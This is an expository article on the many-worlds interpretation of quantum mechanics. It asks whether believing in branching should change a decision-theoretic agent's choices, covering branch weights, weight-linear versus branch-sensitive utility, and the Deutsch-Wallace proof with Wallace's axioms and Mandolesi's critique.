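# Utility functions and quantum branches: whether believing in many worlds should change what an agent does, and whether powerful agents would care

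## Quantum branches, branch weights and utility functions

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that the quantum state of the universe never collapses, so every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. The American physicist Hugh Everett III published the idea in 1957. On the more familiar view, only one outcome occurs, by chance. Physics and its philosophy address which view is true, but whether the answer should change what an agent does is a separate question that depends largely on what the agent values. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent's values with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the agent's preferences.

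### One measurement

Take an electron and measure its spin along a vertical axis. Spin is a little like the orientation of a tiny magnet, with the peculiarity that a measurement along any axis has only two possible results, here "up" and "down". Before the measurement the electron need not be in either condition. It can be in a superposition, a combination of the two, which physicists write as

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

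The numbers a and b are the amplitudes of the two parts. They can be negative or complex, but their squared sizes always add up to 1. Under the Born rule, the probability of measuring an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If a and b are both 1/√2, roughly 0.71, then "up" and "down" each have probability 1/2.

Physicists resist treating a superposition as mere ignorance about whether an electron is really up or really down, and a measurement along a horizontal axis, with results "right" and "left", shows why. An electron that is definitely up gives "right" half the time, and so does one that is definitely down, so a batch containing some of each would also give "right" half the time. But an electron with a = b = 1/√2 gives "right" every time, because the amplitude for "right" is (a + b)/√2, which here equals 1. If the sign of b is reversed, that amplitude becomes 0, although the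 probabilities of "up" and "down" are unchanged. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, and physicists call this adding and cancelling interference.

Now treat the measuring device as one more physical object. If the electron is up, the device's pointer swings to "up"; if the electron is down, the pointer swings to "down". The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change over time, acts on each part of a superposition separately. An electron in a superposition therefore brings the pointer into it:

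a|up⟩|pointer at "up"⟩ + b|down⟩|pointer at "down"⟩

Someone who looks at the pointer joins the superposition too. One part then contains a person who has seen "up", and the other a person who has seen "down". Yet every experimenter reports a single result. Philosophers of physics call this mismatch between the equation and the recorded results the measurement problem. It doesn't arise in classical mechanics, where, as the course guide *The Many Hidden Worlds of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) remarks, one simply goes and measures things.

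A collapse theory closes the gap by removing one of the parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* describes the older version, in which observation by someone outside the system causes the collapse. In other versions a physical process causes it, with no observer needed. Either way, only one outcome occurs, and the Born rule gives the probability of each. On the many-worlds interpretation, the Schrödinger equation holds without exception, both parts persist, and the experimenter has two successors who have seen different outcomes.

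The two successors never notice each other because of decoherence, the process by which parts of the quantum state stop interfering. Guido Bacciagaluppi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003), describes the theory of decoherence as the study of spontaneous interactions between a system and its environment that suppress interference. Air molecules and particles of light constantly bounce off the pointer, and how they bounce depends on where it stands. Very soon the two parts of the state differ in the condition of an enormous number of particles. To make the parts interfere again, someone would have to undo all of these differences. Each part is then a branch, which for practical purposes behaves like a separate, nearly classical world with one pointer reading.

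Decoherence happens on either view, but unlike collapse, it leaves both parts of the superposition in place. The review *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* quotes a warning from the physicists Claus Kiefer and Erich Joos that statements equating decoherence with collapse are "certainly unfounded". A collapse theorist holds that one part disappears after decoherence, or has already disappeared, while an Everettian holds that both remain.

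An experiment could in principle distinguish many worlds from collapse theories. Lev Vaidman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026) that it would have to undo a measurement, including the changes to the macroscopic device, and look for interference between the worlds. That is far beyond any foreseeable technology. The largest superpositions he mentions involve an acoustic resonator of 10¹⁶ atoms, which is only on the threshold of the macroscopic. Some collapse models also predict slight violations of energy conservation, and experiments have already ruled out a number of these models. Anyone may reasonably act differently if they expect different results, so differences in prediction would make it harder to tell whether belief in many worlds should itself change a choice. "Collapse theory" will therefore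 mean one whose predictions match those of many worlds in every feasible test.

### Branches have weights but no definite number

Suppose instead that someone prepares the electron so that the squared amplitudes are 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". On a collapse theory, "up" is then twice as probable as "down". On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, as they did when the amplitudes were equal, but the branch weights differ. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, so the "up" branch has weight 2/3 and the "down" branch 1/3. Vaidman calls this quantity the "measure of existence" of a world, and many authors just call it "measure".

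The inhabitants of a branch cannot feel its weight. A person in a branch of very small weight sees colours just as brightly as anyone else, and their body is just as heavy. Physically, a branch's weight affects how it could interfere with other branches, in experiments that nobody can perform. It also equals the probability that a collapse theory assigns to the same outcome. Whether it should be called a probability when every outcome occurs is disputed.

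Branch weights at least follow the arithmetic of probability. They sum to 1, and when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original. If an experimenter measures a second electron prepared in the same way, the four possible records have weights of 4/9 for up-up, 2/9 for up-down, 2/9 for down-up and 1/9 for down-down. The two that begin with "up" add up to 6/9, or 2/3, which is the weight the first "up" branch had before it split.

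A trivial act after the measurement can change the number of branches with each outcome, but not their total weight. In the single-measurement example, suppose the experimenter who sees "up" then tosses a fair quantum coin. (A quantum coin is a random device whose outcomes all occur, in different branches, if many worlds is true.) There are now two "up" branches of weight 1/3 and one "down" branch of weight 1/3. If instead the experimenter who sees "down" tosses the coin, there is one "up" branch of weight 2/3 and there are two "down" branches of weight 1/6. The total weight of "up" stays at 2/3 either way.

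On the decoherence account, there is also no exact number of branches to count. Interactions with the environment go on everywhere and suppress interference by degrees. Nothing in the physics fixes how little interference must remain, or how far an object must have moved, before two parts of the state are two branches. In Vaidman's example, if two parts of the state differ only by a shift of a cat much smaller than its quantum uncertainty in position, the cat is in the same place in both. The smallest shift that anyone could notice is vastly larger, and one may draw the line anywhere between these limits. There is also no precise moment at which a split takes place. Bacciagaluppi, in *Notes to The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics*, raises the related difficulty that there are many inequivalent ways to select a set of decoherent histories, which are alternative courses of events that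 do not interfere with one another.

A fine-grained description might thus divide the "up" part of the state into trillions of branches, while a coarse one divides it into a handful. In both descriptions, the weights of these branches add up to 2/3, to within an error too small for anyone to detect. The total weight of the branches in which the pointer reads "up" is therefore well defined, but the number of such branches is undefined until someone chooses a level of detail, and it depends on that choice.

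The boundaries between branches are blurred, but the existence of branches is not arbitrary. Mathematically, one can divide the quantum state in infinitely many ways, including some in which a single part contains a pointer in two places at once. But physical interactions are local, and Vaidman explains that such a part would itself split almost instantly, too fast for any creature to perceive it and act. Only parts in which large objects have fairly definite positions last long enough for anyone to live in them.

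### Utility, risk and independence

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a machine. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard way to evaluate an option that could lead to several outcomes is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, which gives the option's expected utility.

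Suppose an agent must choose between £500 for certain and a bet on the electron with the unequal amplitudes, which pays £900 on "up" and nothing on "down". On a collapse theory the bet pays £600 on average, so an agent whose utility equals its money will take it. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money will take the £500, because the bet has an expected utility of 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 0 = 20, while the £500 has a utility of about 22.4. This agent would prefer any certain sum above £400 to the bet, so it would give up almost £200 of average payout to avoid the risk.

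The shape of the utility function explains this. The first £400 brings this agent 20 units of utility, and the next £500 only 10 more. A function that flattens out like this is concave, and in standard decision theory being risk averse about money is the same thing as having a concave utility function for money. The curvature describes how much money is worth to the agent within an outcome. The value of the bet is still linear in probability, so each extra percentage point of probability for "up" adds 0.3 units, whatever the starting probability.

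The classic argument for averaging over outcomes is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. An agent might instead look only at the worst outcome, or dislike a wide spread of outcomes for its own sake. The theorem deals with lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and with an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences do not run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. The fourth condition is independence. According to the theorem, an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. The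 conditions do not determine what the agent should want.

Later arguments rely mainly on the independence axiom, which says that for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". The square-root agent satisfies this axiom. For example, it prefers the certain £500 to the bet. If it gets its choice only when a fair coin lands heads, and £100 on tails either way, its expected utility is 16.2 with the £500 and 15 with the bet, so it still prefers the £500.

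The usual defence of the independence axiom considers each side of the coin separately. If the coin lands tails, the agent's choice between A and B made no difference. If it lands heads, C never happened, so it should not affect the choice. This defence assumes that only one side of the coin comes up, so whether independence applies to an agent that believes both do is a separate question.

Such an agent has to value a future made up of several branches. If many worlds is true, the bet on the electron is certain to lead to a future with £900 in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. In Plus Magazine's *Playing games in many worlds*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace suggests approaching this through preferences and choices, which make sense even to someone who finds probability obscure. He says we can learn what probabilities people assign by asking which bets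 they would take. One possible valuation replaces probabilities with branch weights, so that the square-root agent again values the bet at 20. An agent is weight-linear if it values every branching future at the sum of each branch's value times its weight, and branch-sensitive otherwise.

### The question on LessWrong

On 15 December 2019, a contributor writing as mako yass asked on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, when believing in many worlds would change an agent's choice. The post, whose title begins *When would an agent do something different*, complains that nobody seemed able to identify a situation in which the difference between many worlds and collapse clearly mattered to a decision (GreaterWrong, 2019). If there were no such situation, a pragmatist, who judges ideas by the difference they make in practice, would dismiss the dispute as meaningless.

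Several of the replies mistakenly relied on cases where the two theories make different predictions. One suggested that a believer in collapse would be less likely to invest in quantum computers, which depend on large superpositions that a collapse might destroy. Another imagined a person inside an interferometer, a device that splits a quantum state along two paths and recombines them. Halfway through, a believer in collapse would expect to come out of either exit with equal probability, whereas an Everettian might be sure of one in particular. Both differences disappear if the collapse theory makes the same predictions as many worlds.

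A third reply was that one can always construct an agent that wants to do a certain thing if and only if many worlds is true. This was harder to fault but less interesting. In the discussion, mako yass asked for agents that were plausible models of agency, because a pointedly irrational agent whose actions depended on the foundations of physics would not be very informative.

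## When belief in many worlds changes nothing

A short calculation shows that the agents decision theory usually describes would make the same choices whether they believed in many worlds or in collapse, provided they use branch weights the way they would use probabilities. These agents are therefore not the example that mako yass wanted.

### The equivalence condition

Suppose an act could lead to several outcomes, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a collapse theory gives outcome xᵢ the probability pᵢ. An agent with utility function u that believes this theory values the act at its expected utility,

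Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". Now let wᵢ be the total weight of the branches in which xᵢ occurs if many worlds is true. A weight-linear agent that believes in many worlds values the act at

Σ wᵢ u(xᵢ)

But pᵢ and wᵢ are the same number, so the two sums are equal for every act, and the agent ranks its options in the same order whichever theory it believes. The ranking is also the same if the agent is unsure which theory is true. If it gives many worlds a 30% chance of being true, for example, it averages two equal numbers for each act.

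In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vaidman uses the name "Behavior Principle" for caring about each branch in proportion to its weight. He expects people who follow it to act much like believers in collapse, because those believers care more about more probable futures.

The result requires u to be the same function in both sums, so learning that many worlds is true must not change the agent's tastes. It also requires u to apply to what happens within a single branch. Apart from these two conditions, the agent may value whatever it likes. It "remains free to enjoy dancing in the rain", as the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003).

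Greaves argues that people still make real choices under many worlds. Someone who chooses one quantum bet over another brings about all the branches of the chosen bet and none of the other's. In Greaves's view, the objection that nobody really chooses, because every decision goes every way in some branch, confuses the options with the outcomes of an option. A quantum event in the brain might occasionally tip a decision, but a decision is not itself a measurement that has every option as a result.

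### A million lives or a quantum coin

Suppose an agent wants there to be good lives and has two options. Act A produces 1 million good lives in every branch. Act B is to toss a quantum coin with equal weights, which produces 2.2 million good lives on heads and none on tails.

Let n be the number of good lives in a branch, in millions. If the agent's utility is n, act A is worth 1 and act B is worth ½ × 2.2 + ½ × 0 = 1.1, so the agent chooses B. If its utility is √n, act A is worth 1 and act B is worth ½ × √2.2, or about 0.742, so the agent chooses A. Heads would have to produce 4 million good lives for this second agent to value B as much as A. Both choices are the same whether the halves are probabilities or branch weights.

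Under many worlds, the square-root agent turns down act B out of ordinary risk aversion, which is different from branch-sensitivity. Act B would leave half of the future, by weight, with none of these lives and the other half with 2.2 million. The agent refuses because a second million lives in the same branch adds less utility than the first did (about 0.41 against 1). This can look like an objection to inequality between branches, but the agent never compares one branch with another. An agent that believed in collapse and had the same utility function would refuse the same gamble for the same reason.

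It matters that the square root applies inside each branch. An agent could instead add up the lives in everything that exists, counting those in each branch in proportion to its weight, and then take the square root of the total. If this agent believes in collapse, it expects B to produce either 2.2 million lives or none, values B at 0.742, and chooses A. If it believes in many worlds, it expects B to produce a weighted total of 1.1 million with certainty, values B at about 1.049, and chooses B. This agent is branch-sensitive, although it uses the same weights and the same square root as an agent that isn't.

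### Weight as probability and weight as structure

"Caring about branch weight" can therefore mean two different things. An agent may use weights as it would use probabilities, to settle how much each outcome counts in the sum, as every weight-linear agent does. Or it may care about the branch structure itself, such as how evenly good lives are spread over the branches or whether at least one branch contains any. A believer in collapse can't have such preferences about real branches, since on that view only one outcome becomes real.

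An act whose outcome is uncertain but the same in every branch can help distinguish the two attitudes. Suppose act C brings about 2.2 million good lives if some digit of pi that nobody has computed is even, and none if it is odd. The digit is the same in every branch, so C produces those lives either in every branch or in none. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of ½ will value C exactly as it values B if it believes in collapse, or if it believes in many worlds and is weight-linear. If an agent prefers one of these acts to the other because it believes in many worlds, it cares about branch structure.

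In an example from Vaidman, a captor forces someone to play Russian roulette but lets them choose between a quantum and a classical firing mechanism. A believer in many worlds should choose the quantum mechanism if they want above all to have at least one surviving successor. If they are terrified of dying, they should choose the classical one, because it might not kill them in any branch. When the odds are equal, a believer in collapse has neither of these reasons to prefer one mechanism.

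Greaves describes branch weight as a measure of how much an agent cares about each of its futures. This leads to the ordinary weighted sum, even though it sounds like a concern with branch structure. She starts from the point that decision theory normally deals with uncertainty, whereas an Everettian who knows the quantum state knows everything that will happen. Simon Saunders and Wallace had suggested that a person about to split should still feel uncertain about which successor they will become. Greaves disagrees, arguing that uncertainty requires ignorance of some fact and that there is no fact about which successor is the real one. On her view, someone about to measure an electron's spin should be certain of seeing "up" and certain of seeing "down", although no successor will see both.

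Greaves replaces uncertainty with concern for the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that there are later people with the right similarities and causal connections to oneself now. On this view, a person who will have several such successors has the usual reason to care about each of them. But this view gives no rule for weighing their interests against each other, and Greaves illustrates the problem with an example in which she can sign a form. If she signs, her successor who sees "up" must eat olives, which she hates, and her successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither eats anything.

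Suppose the olives have a utility of −1, going hungry 0 and the chocolate 1. With the electron whose "up" branch has weight 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so she shouldn't sign. If the weights are reversed, signing is worth +1/3, so she should. Greaves would explain the second decision by saying that the signer cares more about the successor who sees "down". Greaves would not say that this successor is more likely to exist or more real, though she is willing to say that there is more of that successor. A believer in collapse would sign in the same cases but explain it by the odds, so the choices alone would not show which explanation was right.

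### When the predictions differ

The equivalence fails for a less interesting reason if the collapse theory gives probabilities that differ from the branch weights. In the theory of GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, superpositions of large objects collapse spontaneously. Greaves notes that their theory forbids some large-scale interference that many worlds allows. The quantum computers discussed on LessWrong are a similar case, because some collapse theories imply that large quantum computers will fail.

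Suppose an investor can put £100 into a company that will return £900 if its quantum computer works and nothing if it doesn't. A believer in many worlds who thinks the engineers have an even chance of success expects £450 on average. A believer in a collapse theory that rules the machine out expects nothing. An agent whose utility equals its money will invest if it holds the first view and keep the £100 if it holds the second. So will an agent whose utility is the square root of its money, since ½ × √900 = 15 is more than √100 = 10. The change in prediction affects both agents' decisions in the same way, even though their utility functions differ. Two investors who disagreed about the engineering could also make different decisions, whatever they thought of quantum mechanics.

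Vaidman describes a version of a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner in which an outsider with immense technical powers can make whole people undergo quantum interference. A measurement has left a person with two successors, one in a branch with half the weight of the other, and each is about to make a further measurement with two equally weighted results. The outsider could arrange the interference so that the successor in the lighter branch has no future in which the first result occurs, but could not do the same to the successor in the heavier branch. The successor in the lighter branch would then be foolish to bet on the first result at even odds. This, too, is a difference in what to expect, and it would matter to an agent with no special feelings about branches.

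A one-world theory can make the same predictions in practice as many worlds. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and each measurement has only one outcome. According to Vaidman, he and Wallace agree that no realistic experiment could distinguish this theory from many worlds.

### The case for carrying on as before

Several well-known supporters of many worlds recommend the weight-linear attitude, though not always under that name. In *Living in Many Worlds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the theory leaves practical decisions largely unaffected, which he sums up with a phrase from a Greg Egan novel, "it all adds up to normality". Some readers had wondered whether buckling a seat belt in this world made another self more likely to leave theirs unbuckled. Yudkowsky answers that separate branches do not influence each other, and that a choice matters only to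 the branches in its own future. Branching also has no special connection with choosing, since rocks split constantly too.

*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* quotes his practical advice that decision theory should "(almost always)" be the same for a 90% probability as for 9 out of 10 worlds. Tiny weights are harder to handle, because people are bad at scaling down their excitement by a factor of many millions. Someone who picks lottery numbers with a quantum device can guarantee that one of their successors wins the jackpot, but the winning branch has so little weight that it should hardly affect the decision to buy a ticket.

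Yudkowsky allows that many worlds has some ethical implications. He finds average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average quality of life rather than the highest total, more attractive if many worlds is true, because other branches already contain plenty of people of every kind. An agent that accepts this argument changes its utility function when it comes to believe in many worlds, so u is no longer the same in both sums and the equivalence doesn't apply.

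*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* agrees that many worlds should not change people's decisions, but argues that it could change how they feel about those decisions. Giving up one of two good options may be easier for someone who thinks another version of them enjoys it. But if that thought makes the loss itself less bad, the loss has a different utility for someone who believes in many worlds, and their decisions may change after all.

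In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, an extract from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, the physicist Sean Carroll asks whether branching should affect how we live and answers "Largely—no". In one example, a philanthropist offers an experimenter a million dollars if an electron turns out to be spin-up, in return for one dollar if it turns out to be spin-down. With equal weights the offer is worth $499,999.50 on average, and Carroll would accept it, although one of his successors is certain to lose a dollar. If he had already seen "down" when the philanthropist arrived, he would refuse to pay, because the person who receives the million is by then someone else.

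Carroll also considers a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible and thinks of each branching as a new copy of the universe. By that reasoning, this person should build a machine that constantly measures electrons. After ten measurements with two results each, there would be 1,024 copies of everyone's well-being. Carroll responds by multiplying the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight. Each of the 1,024 branches then contributes 1/1,024 as much as the original did, so the machine doesn't increase total well-being.

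Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, defends a similar conclusion for people whose priority is to reduce suffering. The philosopher David Pearce thinks that believers in many worlds should drive "ultracautiously" to injure people in as few branches as possible. Vinding replies that they should minimise expected suffering, as they should in a single world. If a journey carries a one-in-a-million risk of an injury, then under many worlds the injury certainly occurs, but in branches with a total weight of one millionth. It therefore counts for a millionth of its full badness, as it would in a single world. Extreme caution can also cause suffering by making people less effective at preventing it. The thought of real victims might well convince drivers that they have been careless, but they would then have been careless by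 one-world standards too.

Vinding adds that in a large enough universe, every accident with even a slight probability already happens somewhere, so anyone who draws radical conclusions from that fact could have drawn them without quantum mechanics. He also admits that his view may be "strongly biased" because he very much wants to preserve common sense.

### Whether the argument is circular

For a weight-linear agent, the equivalence is simple arithmetic, so the argument doesn't assume what it should prove. That objection is stronger against the broader claim that nobody should choose differently after coming to believe in many worlds.

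Carroll's case for weighting utility starts from beliefs. After a measurement, but before looking at the result, an observer is already in one branch without knowing which. In Vaidman's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to one of two rooms, depending on the result. The experimenter wakes up with closed eyes and wonders which room it is. According to *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, the only rational way to divide one's belief between the branches is in proportion to their weights. The argument uses the principle that changing only the environment doesn't affect the probabilities of outcomes in a local system. Carroll then points out that energy is conserved only if one multiplies the energy in each branch by the branch's weight, and he finds it sensible to weight utility the same way.

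Carroll's reasons count against treating every branch as a full new universe, but even if the claim about belief is correct, they don't show that an agent must apply its utility function to each branch separately. The agent that takes the square root of the weighted total can agree that someone who wakes up after act B should be 50% confident of being in the branch with 2.2 million good lives. It can also agree that branching divides the universe rather than duplicating it, since it too multiplies the lives in each branch by the branch's weight. Yet it values act B at 1.049 if many worlds is true and at 0.742 if it isn't.

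Greaves concedes that some of the principles that would force an agent to follow the weights beg the question against anyone who cares about branch structure. She falls back on accepting, as a basic fact about rationality, that an Everettian should care about successors in proportion to their weights. She thinks this is no worse than believing in chance, since believers in chance can't explain why probable outcomes should matter more than improbable ones either. Wallace argues similarly in Plus Magazine that people who accept the Born rule's numbers as probabilities in one world have no reason to reject them as probabilities in many.

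Greaves also suggests that Everettians need the weights to trust the evidence for quantum mechanics. Physicists believe the theory because experiments produce results in roughly the proportions that the Born rule predicts. Under many worlds, every other sequence of results that the theory allows also occurs in some branch. Unless the branches with very unusual results have little weight, it is hard to see why the results in this branch should support the theory. She offers this as a conjecture, supported by an argument from betting.

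These comparisons give weights as good a claim to guide action as chances have, but they are less effective against an agent that accepts the weights and also cares how outcomes are distributed across branches. Under many worlds all the outcomes occur, rather than just one, so an agent can compare them and might prefer them to be equal, or might dislike the worst of them more than its weight would suggest. Carroll concedes that someone devoted entirely to equality could object under many worlds to an experiment they would welcome under collapse, though he doesn't share that concern. Showing that such a person is irrational requires a further argument, which David Deutsch and Wallace have tried to supply with a proof that rational agents must be weight-linear.

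## The argument that rational agents must follow branch weights

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that anyone who accepts many worlds and chooses rationally must bet as though branch weights were probabilities. Wallace reconstructed Deutsch's proof step by step in *Everettian Rationality* (2002) and derived the same result from explicit axioms in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). If this result, known as the Deutsch-Wallace theorem, is right about rationality, an agent that wants equality between branches, or as many branches as possible, makes the same kind of mistake as an agent with circular preferences.

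The theorem would establish more than decision theory does for ordinary chances. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between bets meet certain conditions acts as if it gave each outcome some probability and maximised expected utility. His conditions don't fix those probabilities, so an agent can satisfy them while being 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads. Most philosophers rule this agent out by adding the principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances. Wallace points out that they assume this principle without proving it. He claims to prove the corresponding principle for branch weights, while leaving the utility of each reward up to the agent.

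### From symmetry to odds of two to one

Take an electron with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". Bet A gives the agent a prize on "up", and bet B gives the same prize on "down". After the measurement and the payout, the two bets leave these states:

A: √(1/2) |up⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩|no prize⟩

B: √(1/2) |up⟩|no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩|prize⟩

Suppose the agent cares about the prize and not about the spin. Its successors could then destroy every record of the spin, for example by throwing the apparatus away unread, and none of them would mind. After that, both bets leave the same state:

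√(1/2) |prize⟩ + √(1/2) |no prize⟩

An agent that cares only about what its acts produce has no reason to prefer one route to this state over the other. Since it is also indifferent to the erasure, it must be indifferent between A and B themselves. The argument fails if the amplitudes a and b are unequal, because A would then leave a|prize⟩ + b|no prize⟩ and B would leave b|prize⟩ + a|no prize⟩, which are different states.

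The symmetry constrains an agent's preferences only under many worlds, where the quantum state is all there is. In a one-world theory, only one of "up" and "down" will occur, so one of the two bets would win and the other would lose. In Bohmian mechanics, for instance, the positions of the particles determine the result. Two experiments can share a quantum state but differ in those positions, and an agent could reasonably prefer the one that will pay. Wallace gives this as the reason the theorem has no consequences for such theories.

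Deutsch derives a price from indifference by also assuming that if a bet is worth V to the agent, the other side of the bet is worth −V. Suppose bet A pays £900 on "up" and nothing on "down", and is worth V. The other side loses £900 on "up" and nothing on "down", so it is worth −V. Adding a guaranteed £900 to that side gives nothing on "up" and £900 on "down", which is bet B. So B is worth £900 − V. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so V = £900 − V, and V is £450.

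Now let "up" have weight 2/3 and "down" 1/3, with the prize on "up":

√(2/3) |up⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩|no prize⟩

The successor who has the prize could make a further measurement with two equally weighted results, X and Y, that leaves the prize alone. The state would become

√(1/3) |X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩|no prize⟩

If the successor doesn't care about the extra measurement, the agent shouldn't care about it beforehand. There are now three parts of equal weight, and the swapping argument shows that it cannot matter which two contain the prize.

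Suppose there are three tickets that each pay £900, one on X, one on Y and one on "down". Together they pay £900 for certain. By symmetry they are equally valuable, so an agent that would pay the same for a ticket whatever other tickets it already held would value each at £300. The original bet on "up" amounts to the first two tickets, so it is worth £600. The agent would risk £600 to gain £300, which is odds of two to one on "up". Weights that are other fractions need more branches. For a weight that isn't a fraction, Deutsch bounds the bet's value by comparing it with slightly better and slightly worse bets whose weights are fractions.

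These assumptions about money are strong. Wallace admits that they would make it rational to bet the mortgage on a one-in-a-million chance of winning the gross national product of Europe. The 2009 version doesn't need them. It assigns a utility of 1 to a good reward, say £900, and 0 to a bad one, say nothing. The utility of £500 is the weight at which the agent would be indifferent between £500 in every branch and £900 in branches of that total weight and nothing in the rest. For the agent whose utility is the square root of its money, this weight is about 0.745. The bet on "up" offers £900 with a weight of 2/3, so the agent turns it down, just as it would under collapse.

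### What the axioms exclude

Some of Wallace's axioms define which acts are available to the agent. They allow it to deliver any reward in any branch, arrange a measurement with any weights, and erase records that don't concern it. The axioms in the table restrict its preferences.

| Axiom | In plain words | A preference it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences don't run in a circle | A over B, B over C, and C over A |
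| Diachronic consistency | If every successor will prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent prefers it now | Wanting successors to have different careers when each would choose the same one |
| Microstate indifference | Microscopic details don't matter within what is, for the agent, the same situation | Caring about the exact position of one air molecule |
| Branching indifference | Splitting a branch without changing any rewards doesn't matter | Wanting as many successors as possible |
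| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the quantum states they produce | Preferring one of two acts that end in exactly the same state because of how it got there |
| Solution continuity | A preference survives any sufficiently small change in the acts | Wanting a prize in at least one branch, however little that branch weighs |

An earlier version of the proof assumed "Equivalence", roughly the claim that only an outcome's total weight should affect how likely the agent treats it as being. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, objects that this premise already amounts to the Born rule. In the 2009 version, Wallace derives Equivalence as a lemma by erasing records and splitting branches, as in the examples above. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which of those steps an agent may refuse.

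In the first part of *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Mandolesi checks the mathematics and finds it mostly correct, though some details need repair. In the second part (2018), he examines the justification for each axiom. He accepts ordering but finds microstate indifference both faulty and unnecessary for the proof. He thinks most of the other axioms are too poorly supported to count as demands of rationality.

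### Whether an agent can care about splitting

The step from two unequal branches to three equal ones depends on branching indifference. An agent that wanted more successors would welcome the extra measurement, so this step would fail.

Wallace replies that nobody could act on such a wish. By any count, agents branch trillions of times a second, mostly because of chaotic processes that have nothing to do with laboratories. An agent that cared about this would have to track countless microscopic events that never noticeably affect it, and estimate how much branching each act would cause over the whole future of the universe. In an unpublished paper, *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) compares this with wanting to date someone whose body contains a prime number of atoms. A person who professed this desire would have to choose partners on other grounds, which are arguably what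 the person really wants. Wallace keeps the paper online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it.

The same paper shows that a problem would remain even if branches could be counted. In a universe with definite branches and no weights, a coin toss could create a heads branch and a tails branch, and a second toss could then split only the heads branch. By the symmetry argument, the agent should treat heads and tails on the first toss as equally likely. But a single three-way split could have produced the same three final branches, two with heads and one with tails, and symmetry would then give heads a probability of 2/3. Once the records are gone, the two histories end in the same state, so a bet on heads should be worth the same in both, yet the symmetry argument gives it different values. Weights remove the contradiction, because if heads and tails have equal weight after the first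 toss, the three final branches can't all have equal weight.

A further difficulty in quantum mechanics is that the number of branches depends on how detailed the description is. Wallace concludes that a preference about this number is about the description and not about anything in the world.

Mandolesi finds an ambiguity in the statement that an extra measurement leaves the agent's reward unchanged. The statement is true if the reward is cash, but the agent might still care about the measurement. If the reward includes everything the agent cares about, the statement is true only if the agent is already indifferent to branching, which is what Wallace wants to establish. Mandolesi also doubts that the failure of simple counting rules out every alternative. For example, an agent could average the number of branches over a range of reasonable levels of detail, or the ratio between two kinds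 of branches might stay fairly steady even though their numbers do not. He only sketches these ideas and doesn't show that any of them would give stable answers. Until someone does, Wallace's argument is stronger, at least against agents that want their preferences to track something physical.

According to Mandolesi, Wilson (2013) criticises Wallace's arguments for branching indifference but defends the axiom on the basis of indexicalism, roughly the view that each person lives in just one of the many worlds and doesn't know which. If that is right, an extra measurement is irrelevant because the person's life contains the same reward either way. Wallace makes a similar point about Saunders's proposal that a person about to split should feel uncertain about what they will see. Anyone who shares Greaves's doubts about that uncertainty will need another reason to accept the axiom.

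Even a complete defence of branching indifference would not rule out many branch-sensitive agents, because they can satisfy it. For example, an agent that dislikes inequality between branches can measure it by weight. If half the weight has a good outcome and half a bad one, splitting a branch without changing its rewards keeps those proportions the same, so the agent is indifferent to the split.

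### Whether the route to a state can matter

State supervenience seems almost too obvious to state, since two acts that produce exactly the same result seem equally good. Wallace defends it by saying that such acts differ only in what they would have done to quantum states that aren't actual. But a single act in his formalism can stand for a whole series of measurements and payments, so the axiom also requires the agent to ignore the intermediate steps. He defends this by saying that the agent spends its winnings only after the games are over. He adds that physics gives no exact time at which branches split, so caring about the fine details of a branching history is as hopeless as caring about the number of branches.

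Mandolesi answers that bets take time, and that an agent can care about the large steps even though there is no natural shortest interval. One of those steps may be erasing the agent's own memories. Erasing every trace of a bet could take a lot of work, and an agent that doesn't care about the spin may still care about that.

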